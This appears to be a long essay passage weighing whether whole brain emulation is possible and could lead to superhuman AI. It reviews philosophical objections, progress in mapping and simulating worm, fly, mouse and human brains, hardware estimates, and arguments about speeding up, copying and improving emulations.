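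One of Seth's reasons is that engineers designed computers so that the same software could run on different hardware, whereas brains evolved with no need to separate what they do from what they are made of. Much of what a neuron does keeps it alive, and this activity affects its signals. Another reason is that an algorithm stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between two steps, but a living brain can't pause, because it must constantly work against decay. Some biological functions, such as metabolism, require particular materials, and Seth suspects that consciousness is more like these functions than like calculation.

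An older argument for a biological view comes from the philosopher Ned Block, and uses an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. As Mandelbaum (2022) describes in *Everything and More*, people briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four. After the letters disappear, a cue tells them which row to report, and they can name three or four letters from whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can name only three or four letters in total. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve but could access only a few. If so, a leading functionalist theory is wrong to claim that consciousness consists in information being available for thought and speech. Other researchers interpret the result differently, and it would at most refute theories that tie consciousness to being able to report or think about something, so a functionalist could look for some other function.

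Seth's critics question his distinction between living things and machines. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers Seth's view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Seth does not claim that artificial consciousness is impossible. He thinks it is unlikely on the current path of AI, but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. An emulation on an ordinary computer would be organised like a brain but would not be alive, so his view gives a reason to doubt that it would be conscious.

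Other thinkers hold that a mind needs a body for thought as well as feeling. According to the theory of the embodied mind, moving around and handling things is itself part of thinking, so an isolated brain would not have a working mind. Mandelbaum doesn't regard this as a deep obstacle. Engineers who could copy an entire brain could also give it simulated senses, limbs and surroundings, a far easier task. They would need to include some body chemistry too, since hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs affect behaviour.

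### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Penrose goes further than Searle or Seth and claims that no ordinary computer could even do everything a human mind does. His main argument relies on a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules that a computer could apply to derive theorems from them. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that means, in effect, "F does not prove this sentence". If F is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true.

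Penrose applies this to mathematicians roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that some algorithm produces everything a human mathematician can establish about arithmetic. Let F be the formal system that corresponds to it.
2. The mathematician can see that F is consistent, and therefore that G is true.
3. F cannot prove G.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that the algorithm cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

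The argument doesn't depend on which algorithm anyone chooses, so Penrose concludes that mathematical insight is not the work of any algorithm.

The standard reply is that step 2 of this argument is unjustified. Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To establish G, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture all of her mathematical reasoning, so it would be enormously complicated. She might not know which system it was, let alone be able to check it for contradictions. F might also be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, spent years developing a system of axioms that seemed obviously true to him, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

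Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they can see to be true in principle. But mathematicians can correct mistakes one at a time without knowing that no contradiction remains. Turing had made the related point in 1950 that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines. Most logicians who have discussed Penrose's argument reject it.

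Penrose's conclusion could be true even though his argument from Gödel fails. In his review of Moravec, he points out that mathematicians know of many precisely defined procedures that no computer can carry out, and he suggests that the laws of physics behind conscious thought may be of this kind. This is a coherent possibility, but without the argument from Gödel there is little reason to expect it.

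### Are minds too complex to model?

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, also argue that a machine with human-level intelligence is impossible, but for a different mathematical reason. Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and Smith, a philosopher, say that human intelligence belongs to a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that no one can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it operate inside a computer. In a review of the book, the AI researcher Walid Saba (2022) called this perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI.

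The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists the seven features that they find in complex systems:

- The system's parts and boundaries change over time.
- Different kinds of parts interact in different ways, and can change their roles.
- Several of the basic physical forces act at once.
- Averages over the system's possible states do not predict its path.
- A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down.
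- The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- Small differences at the start can grow into large ones.

Weather has these features, which is one reason forecasts lose accuracy so quickly. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a model of a brain would go wrong in the same way.

Simon replies that they confuse reproducing a particular person's mind with building an intelligent machine. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. Similarly, an emulation might soon diverge from the person whose brain it copied and still be as intelligent as that person. An extra cup of coffee would also have sent the original's thoughts in a different direction. Unpredictability is a serious problem for people who hope to live on as software, but much less of one for people who only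 want an intelligent machine.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that people cope with complex surroundings in ways that a computer's imperfect models would not allow. But Simon observes that people cope with hurricanes partly by using computer models, and those models are imperfect. Either imperfect models are good enough for coping, in which case a machine can use them too, or people don't really cope either.

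Rapaport's main criticism is that Landgrebe and Smith claim a logical impossibility but give evidence only of a present inability. They compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof, and in several places they say only that "existing" mathematics cannot do the job. In a 2022 University at Buffalo press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world*, Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. But the invention of calculus shows that very large advances in mathematics do happen.

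Rapaport also accuses them of demanding perfection. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car can be useful without a mathematical proof that it is safe. They reply that their argument doesn't depend on perfection, because mathematicians can't model even a foraging parrot's intelligence at any level of exactness. This claim is stronger and harder to believe, since forecasters model the weather well enough to be useful for several days. Progress in language software also counts against them. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation, but Rapaport noted in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably responds this way. They regard ChatGPT as a program that computes likely sequences of symbols and understands nothing. This is Searle's objection, and anyone who makes it concedes that the program responds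 appropriately.

### Accepting computationalism but doubting emulation

Mandelbaum shows that someone can believe the mind is a computation and still doubt that anyone could copy it by emulating a brain. He concentrates on the proposal to copy a brain's connectome, or wiring diagram. A connectome leaves out chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which can change how a neuron behaves or switch a whole circuit on or off. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, these chemicals affect every neuron and every synapse. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without altering the connectome. So two brains with identical wiring could be in very different states of mind.

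According to Mandelbaum, this leaves believers in emulation with two options. They could accept that consciousness depends on the brain's particular biology, in which case computationalism is not true of the whole mind. Or they could become what he calls subneural functionalists, who hold that the mind is defined by what its parts do, but that these parts are much smaller than neurons. They could then keep computationalism, but would have to copy the brain in much finer detail. Engineers would need to know much more about how the brain works, and if they had to copy every molecule, the model might be too large for any computer to run.

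Mandelbaum's evidence is strong against copying the connectome alone, but weaker against emulation in general, because a copy could include much more detail than a wiring diagram without reproducing every molecule. For example, a model could represent the dopamine in a small region by a single concentration. Nobody knows whether that would be enough. A 2009 post for The New Atlantis pointed out that small errors in modelling neurons might cancel out as noise, or might add up to very different behaviour. How detailed the copy would need to be, and whether engineers could make it, are practical questions as much as philosophical ones.

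### Competence and consciousness

An AI takeover requires a machine that can plan, persuade and solve problems, whether or not it feels anything. Seth separates the two, defining intelligence by what a system can do and consciousness by whether there is "something it is like" to be that system. Searle's chess version of the Chinese room, from his 1999 review, illustrates the distinction. A man follows a rule book without knowing that the symbols stand for chess pieces. He understands nothing about chess, but Searle agrees that he will win if the rule book is good enough.

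The objections therefore matter to the takeover argument in very different ways.

| Critic | What the critic denies | If the critic is right |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | That running a program is enough for understanding or consciousness | The machine could still act as a person does |
| Seth | That computation is enough for consciousness | The machine could still be highly intelligent |
| Mandelbaum | That a copy of the wiring would reproduce the mind | Emulation needs far more detail; brain-like AI may not |
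| Penrose | That a computer could reproduce conscious thought or everything it achieves | An ordinary computer could not match people in every respect |
| Landgrebe and Smith | That a computer could equal human intelligence | The argument fails for every kind of computer |

Penrose wrote in 1990 that if Searle were right and people built the robots anyway, computers could take over from people and rule the planet without being conscious. His own view was that computers would never achieve genuine understanding and would remain subservient. But a lack of understanding doesn't guarantee subservience. A machine might lack a mathematician's insight and still be better than people at finance, hacking or designing weapons, and it isn't obvious that taking control would require the kind of insight Penrose has in mind.

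Consciousness would still matter if a machine needed it to act, and Mandelbaum argues that a machine might. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires, and without desires it would do nothing on its own. He allows that machines such as cars and calculators do things without motivation, but only because motivated people design and use them. Seth also accepts that some forms of intelligence may need consciousness.

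This objection fails against a successful emulation, though it is the best attempt to turn an objection about consciousness into one about competence. The person whose brain the engineers copied pursues goals, so an emulation that sat idle would not be reproducing that brain's outputs. It would be a failed copy, and its makers could see that. If the emulation pursued the same goals by the same means, its lack of feelings would make no difference to anyone who opposed it.

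## How close is anyone to running a brain on a computer?

Nobody has emulated the brain of any animal. The closest attempts are computer models of a roundworm and a fruit fly, which reproduce a few of each animal's behaviours but leave out much of what happens in its nervous system. Scientists have mapped the wiring of roughly a millionth of one human brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "minimal brain emulation" for a model that does just enough to count as an emulation rather than a simulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of the same research, list what such a model needs:

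- It covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- Its wiring follows an accurate map of the real brain's synapses.
- It includes different types of cell.
- Its neurons are at least "point neurons", simplified units that add up their inputs and fire when the total reaches a threshold.
- It works on the timescale of spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send, each of which lasts about a millisecond.

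A model could meet all five requirements and still be a poor copy, because the list covers what goes into the model and not how well it predicts the brain. Schons, who led the research, argues in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a model must also include some cells other than neurons, chemical signals such as hormones, and the changes in wiring that come with activity. He says no existing model has all of these.

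### Recording, mapping and running

Scientists record a living brain first, map its wiring after death, and then run a model that combines the two.

Most large recordings use calcium imaging. Scientists alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when calcium flows into them, which happens when they fire, and then film the glow through a microscope. They have filmed about a million neurons at once in the cortex of a mouse. But they usually capture only 1 to 30 pictures a second, so they miss many individual spikes. Electrodes record every spike, but only from the few hundred or few thousand neurons near them. A newer method called voltage imaging shows spikes directly, and one team has used it on 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish. Nobody has recorded single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. MRI can scan a whole living human brain, but it can't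 pick out single neurons.

To map the wiring, technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect and roughly how many synapses they share, but the microscope reveals little about the molecules that determine how strong each synapse is.

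Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron and that recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. Even at $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds research, estimated that a mouse connectome could take 17 years, with imaging costing $200–300 million and correcting errors by hand costing $7–21 billion.

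Schons now thinks that $100 million and about five years would be enough for the mouse, which is about $1.40 per neuron. He relies on three recent advances:

- a polymer that swells brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can trace it
- protein labels that make each neuron light up in its own colour
- software from Google that checks traced neurons automatically

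Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain this way. At the same price per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost about $120 billion, and the images would fill between 1 and 2.8 billion terabytes before compression.

In the last stage, modellers choose equations for the neurons and synapses, connect the simulated neurons according to the connectome, and adjust the unknown values until the model's activity matches the recordings. They can then test the model on recordings they held back, or connect it to a virtual body and see how it behaves. The main difficulty is that many sets of values can fit the same recordings, so a model may match them even if its values are wrong. Experiments that switch particular neurons on or off help rule out some of the wrong sets.

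Ideally, the recordings and the connectome would come from the same animal, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe such datasets as exceptionally rare. In their figures, coverage falls quickly as brains get larger.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, in several worms | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second |
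| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain, and the nerve cord in a male | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About a million |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Very small areas, in patients |

### The worm and the fish

The worm is the most discouraging case for anyone who hopes to copy a brain. Researchers published its connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work, and an ordinary home computer is powerful enough to run a model of it. Forty years later, no model reproduces everything the worm does.

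OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has produced a virtual worm that can crawl. BAAIWorm, which another team introduced in 2024, goes further by modelling 136 neurons in great detail and connecting them to a body with 96 muscles. What the worm senses affects its neurons, which drive its muscles, and its movement changes what it senses next. It moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. But the team checked only five of its neurons against direct electrical recordings and used those five to estimate the rest.

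Progress is slow partly because neurons also communicate outside the connections on the map. In 2023 Randi and colleagues switched on the worm's neurons with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm model yet includes neuropeptides, a type of signalling molecule. This supports Mandelbaum's argument that a copy of the wiring alone would not reproduce a mind.

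Another problem is that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, so a connectome from one may not fit recordings from another.

Some modellers ignore the wiring and try to predict neural activity from past activity. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict the next 20 seconds or so. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, from the rate at which more data improved the predictions, that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

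Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so scientists can film most of the brain while the animal is alive. A project called ZAPBench recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. The researchers are also mapping the wiring of the same larva's brain, which would give modellers both activity and wiring data from a single vertebrate.

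A smaller study had more encouraging results. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a very simple model from the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem, part of the system that holds the eyes in position. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as recorded in 20 other fish. So wiring from one animal can sometimes predict activity in others, at least in a circuit with a simple, well-understood job.

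### Three claims about flies

The best evidence that a connectome can take modellers a long way comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly's whole brain that was remarkably simple. They started with a table of numbers Aᵢⱼ, each of which gives the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if j inhibits i. Each model neuron has a voltage V, which drifts back to a resting level V₀ when nothing happens:

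τ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V₀)

The constant τ sets how quickly neuron i's voltage, Vᵢ, drifts. Each time neuron j fires, it changes Vᵢ by w × Aᵢⱼ after a short delay. If Vᵢ reaches a threshold, neuron i fires and Vᵢ resets.

The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that every neuron in the model had the same resting level, threshold, time constant and delay. The strength w was also a single number for the whole brain, so the neurons differed only in their wiring. The team found w by trial and error.

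When the team switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread through the network to neurons involved in feeding, and the pattern of firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced part of the circuit for grooming.

This is an impressive result for such a crude model, but it does not meet the requirements for a minimal emulation, since the model's neurons differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit others. The model was also tested on only a few simple reactions, whereas real flies can fly, learn and court mates. Flies may also be unusually well suited to this kind of modelling. Mineault points out that their wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and drives much of what their brains do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the cortex of mammals.

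In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced what many people took to be the first uploaded animal. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a model with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, connected to a virtual fly in a physics simulator. Eon said the virtual fly showed several behaviours. The brain model relied on 2024 work by Shiu, who owns shares in Eon. The connection to the body was new, but other scientists could not check it because Eon had not released it when it made the claim.

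Claims about the accuracy of Eon's fly can refer to its brain model or its behaviour. In 2024, Shiu's team tested how well the brain model predicts which neurons respond in a real fly. A high score on that test would not be evidence that the virtual fly behaves like a real one, or that it does so for the same reasons.

The difference matters because the connectome Shiu used did not include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body. Someone therefore had to decide how the model's output would move the virtual legs. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, this decision is part of G, the rule for producing outputs, and a well-chosen G can make the virtual fly walk realistically even if the brain model is wrong.

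A newer connectome, of a male fly, does include the nerve cord. HHMI Janelia, an American research institute, released it with some help from Google, and by September 2026 people were posting videos of virtual flies controlling a robot and playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show the connectome turning what the fly sensed into movement.

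The Beat Saber fly's creator said that it was overtrained on one song and could not play others. It made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers attached a flexible learning program to the connectome, or adjusted the connections until the fly could do the task. Its success might then come mostly from the learning program and hardly depend on the fly's wiring. Programmers could test this by scrambling the connections and seeing whether the fly performed any worse.

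Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies", and that getting an intact connectome to link sensing and movement is still a research problem. Other experts seem to agree. In May 2026, two months after Eon's announcement, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* still put full emulations of a fly or a larval zebrafish three to eight years away.

### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

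The largest densely mapped piece of a mouse's brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and software has found 523 million synapses in it. People have checked the software's work on only a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres.

Scientists have mapped a similar volume of human cortex, from the temporal lobe. They identified about 16,000 cells in it and fully checked 104. A human brain has a volume of 1 to 1.5 million cubic millimetres, so the sample is about 0.00007% of the whole. (Zanichelli and colleagues also print a figure of 0.000001% in a table, which is far too small.)

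Simulations are much larger than these maps, because modellers can fill in the missing wiring with estimates. A team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. The researchers took the details from databases of cell types and connections, since nobody has a complete wiring map of a mouse's cortex.

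The largest simulation, run in 2024 at Fudan University in China, modeled 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of real speed, so simulating about five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The model reproduced some features of resting brain activity and responded to visual input, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*.

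The Fudan model has as many neurons as a human brain, but it isn't a copy of one. The researchers estimated its wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Such a scan can't show how individual neurons connect, so an enormous number of wiring diagrams would fit it. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has. The model contains none of the author's memories if, as most neuroscientists believe, those memories depend on which of his synapses are strong and which are weak.

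### How large a computer would it take?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million operations a second and between 15 and 30 kilobytes of memory. The range covers both point neurons and more detailed neurons made of five compartments. If human neurons needed the same, the totals for 86 billion of them would be:

| | Per neuron | Whole human brain |
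|---|---|---|
| Operations a second, low estimate | 0.3 million | About 0.03 million trillion |
| Operations a second, high estimate | 4 million | About 0.34 million trillion |
| Memory, low estimate | 15 KB | About 1.3 petabytes |
| Memory, high estimate | 30 KB | About 2.6 petabytes |

Fugaku can carry out more than 0.4 million trillion operations a second, so its raw speed exceeds even the high estimate in the table. But these estimates are very uncertain. The web summary by Zanichelli and colleagues gives 10 million trillion operations a second for a human brain, which is about 30 times the high estimate and 25 times Fugaku's speed. Its memory figure, 1 to 3 petabytes, agrees with the calculation above.

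Memory is a harder problem than speed. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, one of the largest current AI chips, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so just storing the model would take between 4,500 and 9,000 chips. The chips would also have to exchange signals constantly, because a neuron on one chip may connect to neurons on many others. Zanichelli and colleagues regard memory and the speed of the links between chips as the main hardware limits for simulating mammals' brains.

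All these figures apply only if fairly simple neurons are good enough, without the molecular detail that Mandelbaum thinks an emulation might need. At the level of detail most researchers have in mind, the hardware for a human-scale model already exists or could exist fairly soon.

### Why data is the main limit

A faster computer would not make the Fudan model more like its author, because nobody knows the right numbers to put into it. The worm is the clearest example of this problem. Its nervous system is small enough for any modern computer to simulate, but modellers still lack measurements of how most of its neurons and synapses behave.

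Turing described a similar difficulty in 1950. He had written a small program that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number within two seconds, and he defied anyone to use its replies to predict its answer to a number they hadn't tried. Testing every possible number would take over 500 million years. Turing used the example to argue that people can't rule out laws of human behaviour just because nobody has found them. In 2017 Andrew Thwaites and colleagues used the name "Turing's wager" for a more pessimistic conclusion: if observers could not work out a tiny program from its behaviour in a thousand years, they have little hope of working out a brain.

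The wager is a good reason to doubt that anyone could reconstruct a brain just by observing it from the outside. But neuroscientists can also open the brain, trace its wiring and switch single neurons on and off, while Turing's challengers were not allowed to inspect or alter his program. Parts of the brain also have an orderly structure, unlike his program, which behaved like a cipher. In the fly, for example, neurons arranged in a ring work as a compass, and activity moves around the ring as the fly turns.

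The wager applies most directly to living people, whose brains scientists mostly have to study from the outside. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues discussed this problem in a 2026 review of "digital twin" brains, which are models of a particular living person's brain that are continually updated with new measurements. They propose judging such models by how much biological data constrains them rather than by how many neurons they contain. By this measure, they consider today's models only partial counterparts of a brain. They expect future models to combine detailed maps of small samples, statistics about larger regions and an MRI scan of the individual.

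A model with estimated wiring might resemble a typical human brain more than the brain of the person in the scanner. It could still be intelligent, as Simon's reply to Landgrebe and Smith implies. But engineers would have to get the wiring statistics right enough for the model to work, and no simulation of this kind has come close to doing what a person can do.

Stanford University is about to try the outside approach on a large scale. In November 2026 it announced a project to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people (*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, The Transmitter, 2026). The researchers expect to spend five years collecting the data. Participants will watch, listen, remember and describe things while one type of scanner records where activity occurs, to within about a millimetre, and another records when, to within about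 a millisecond.

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) hypothesises that a model required to match both kinds of scan, as well as the participants' behaviour, will show brain activity at a finer resolution than either scan. This could work if the brain's activity is regular enough for the model to infer what the scans miss. But the mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex contained thousands of neurons, and many different patterns of firing among them could produce the same scan.

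Even if the project succeeds, the model would be a simulation in the sense used here, because it would predict the brain's responses without copying its wiring. Stanford wants it for research and medicine, where good predictions could be very useful. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) shows that neuroscientists disagree about whether models like this will even help them understand how the brain works.

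### When might it happen?

Most optimists do not expect a human emulation soon. The Allen Institute, whose researcher Anton Arkhipov is one of Zanichelli's co-authors, says one is likely a few decades away. Schons thinks it plausible that readers of his essay will live to see one.

They propose to start with small animals, where scientists can measure both wiring and activity, and learn how to work out what a neuron does from its connections and molecules. Scientists could then map a human brain after death, with labels for the important molecules, and calculate the activity they could not record. They could take as long as they needed, because dead tissue can be stored. The proposal therefore does not depend on recording every neuron in a living person, which may be physically impossible.

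Past progress gives this plan some support. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scientists can collect data from neurons about a hundred times faster than they could in 2008. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so more money and staff might speed it up considerably. Even the worm's history is less discouraging given that scientists could not switch its neurons on with light until 2005, and that no single laboratory has had all the expertise a full emulation needs.

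The weakest part of the plan is the step from small animals to people. Nobody has shown, even in a worm, that scientists can infer what neurons do across a whole brain from its structure alone. A method that worked in a fly might still fail in a human brain, where so much depends on learning. The zebrafish with both recordings and a connectome should provide an early test. If modellers can use its wiring to predict activity they haven't seen, the forecast of a few decades will look much more reasonable.

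Forecasts in this field also have a poor record. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led a project to simulate a rodent's brain, said that an artificial human brain was possible within ten years. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years of its fly emulation, but scientists have densely mapped only about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and Schons's optimistic estimate is that mapping the rest will take five years. People who work on emulation know the most about it, but they have reasons to be optimistic, including a need for funding.

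Chalmers's premise allows centuries, so it could still be true even if the optimists were wrong by a hundred years, and a delay in emulation would not slow brain-like AI. A delay matters more to people who see emulation as a way to make AI safer. Schons took up the subject partly for this reason, but he has become less sure that emulation would help as AI has advanced so quickly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, considers whether emulated people could provide trustworthy human thinking while others develop superintelligence. If emulation is still decades away, they could help only if superintelligence takes at least as long.

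## Would such a machine outgrow human ability?

Suppose engineers build an emulation of a capable scientist that runs at the same speed as her brain. It would know what she knows and make the same kinds of mistakes. The world would have gained one more scientist, so a defender of step 4 has to explain how the emulation could do better than the original. The usual answer is that people can speed up, copy and edit software in ways they can't with a brain.

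### Running it faster

An emulation running at 100 times real speed would experience a year in 3.65 days, and could do four years of reading and thinking in about two weeks. At 1/120 of real speed, as in the Fudan simulation, the same work would take 480 years. Modellers would need to make that simulation 12,000 times faster to reach 100 times real speed.

Adding processors may not be enough. *How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks* (2019) concludes that conventional processors can't simulate a whole brain, including its learning and development, especially not in real time. Under Amdahl's law, if 1% of a job has to happen in sequence, even an unlimited number of processors can only make the job 100 times faster.

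Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had better results than this might suggest. In *CerebroSim*, they simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. With four times as many nodes (units with two processors each), the model ran about 3.8 times faster. But doubling the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 made a model half the size run only about 1.5 times faster, because communication between processors slowed it down. The synapses were fixed, so the model could not learn and the simulation does not test the 2019 claim about learning.

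The network also limits speed. A message takes about a microsecond to make one hop across LineShine's network, while a signal between neurons usually takes a millisecond or more. At 1,000 times real speed, that millisecond shrinks to a microsecond, which leaves time for only one hop. Running at far more than 100 times real speed would probably need purpose-built hardware.

Greater speed does not by itself give better ideas. Chalmers does not count a system as more intelligent just because it runs faster. A physicist who would not have thought of relativity in a normal lifetime might not think of it in a thousand years either. Waiting for events in the outside world would also slow a fast emulation's progress. An emulation running at 100 times real time would wait more than eight subjective years for the result of a one-month experiment.

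Speed would matter most in a race. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Salamon and Shulman imagine a country four years ahead of its rivals, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If its emulated researchers ran 1,000 times faster than people, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work before anyone caught up. Salamon and Shulman hope the researchers would use that time to make AI safe, but a team with other aims would have the same lead.

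### Making copies

Training a scientist takes decades, but copying an emulated one would take only as long as copying a very large file. Salamon and Shulman argue that if hardware accumulates while people are still working on the software, the first success could quickly lead to billions of copies. Brain emulation gives this argument some support, because its main obstacle is missing data rather than a shortage of computers.

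Billions of copies are still hard to imagine on hardware like today's. The human-scale model that Feng and colleagues ran needs at least 4,608 nodes. LineShine, one of the most powerful computers in the world, has 22,680 nodes, enough for four copies.

A thousand copies of a chemist would know no more law than one copy until some of them studied it. They would also share her blind spots, so they might all miss the same error. But Salamon and Shulman expect copies of one person to have fewer problems working together than strangers do. They also suggest saving an emulation at a moment of peak productivity and restarting it from that point whenever its performance drops. Each restart would erase whatever the emulation had learned since the save, so this method would suit short tasks better than long research projects.

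Large groups of people achieve things that no individual could, and a large group of copies might do the same. If the original was very able, the group could be far more capable than any one person at nearly all intellectual work. It would then count as a superintelligence, although no single copy would be cleverer than the original. The group compares less favourably with a university or a government, which also consists of many people, who are more varied than the copies.

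### Can anyone improve a copied brain?

Chalmers gives the most careful argument for moving from human-level to greater intelligence. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. In slightly simplified form, the argument is:

- (i) If people create AI, they will do it by an extendible method.
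- (ii) If the method is extendible, they will soon be able to extend it.
- (iii) Extending the method will produce AI+.
- (iv) So, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will soon be AI+.

"Soon" here means within decades. Premises (ii) and (iii) follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on premise (i). Having children reliably creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't an extendible method, because parents can't have cleverer children just by getting better at conceiving them. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

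Chalmers accepts that emulation is not obviously extendible beyond human ability. Past a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it a more faithful copy, and a perfect copy of a scientist is no cleverer than the scientist. Making it cleverer would require changing the model, and engineers who had copied a brain without understanding it wouldn't know what to change. Salamon and Shulman compare the brain to "spaghetti code", programmers' name for a program so tangled that it is hard to change one part without breaking another.

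Proponents argue that people could improve brthe emulation by trial and error, since evolution improved brains without understanding them. Engineers would copy the emulation, change its biology or its education, test the result and keep any version that did better. If each test lasted a subjective week, it would take less than two hours at 100 times real speed, but more than two years at 1/120 of real speed. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, models that simulate every spike need a lot of computation and are poorly suited to repeated changes of their settings. Trial and error would therefore be practical only after emulations had become fast and needed little computation.

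There is some reason to think that the brain's design could be improved. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, points out that the brain's energy supply is so limited that no more than about 1% of its neurons can fire at once. An emulation would not have this metabolic limit, so its designers could add neurons or let them fire more often. These changes might not help, however, since a great deal of extra firing in a real brain can be a seizure.

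Chalmers says it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the upper limit of intelligence. This is a good reason to believe that more intelligent minds are possible, but a weaker reason to believe that anyone could reach one by making small changes to a human brain, because almost any small change might make the brain worse. Chalmers replies that there are a huge number of directions to try, and that designers, unlike evolution, can leap to a quite different design. But designers would need to understand intelligence to make such a leap, and emulating a brain was supposed to make that understanding unnecessary.

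Editing could also be cruel, because if emulations have feelings, every failed experiment would leave a damaged person. Salamon and Shulman mention that moral objections might prevent some uses of emulations, and that edited brains could "become inhuman fast".

### Emulations as AI researchers

Salamon and Shulman have another argument, which does not require anyone to edit a brain: emulation is "not a stable resting point". If human researchers can design artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, then emulated researchers can design it faster. So a world with emulations would either go on to build another kind of AI or somehow stop the research for good. Chalmers similarly defends premise (i) by saying that a non-extendible method may soon lead people to an extendible one.

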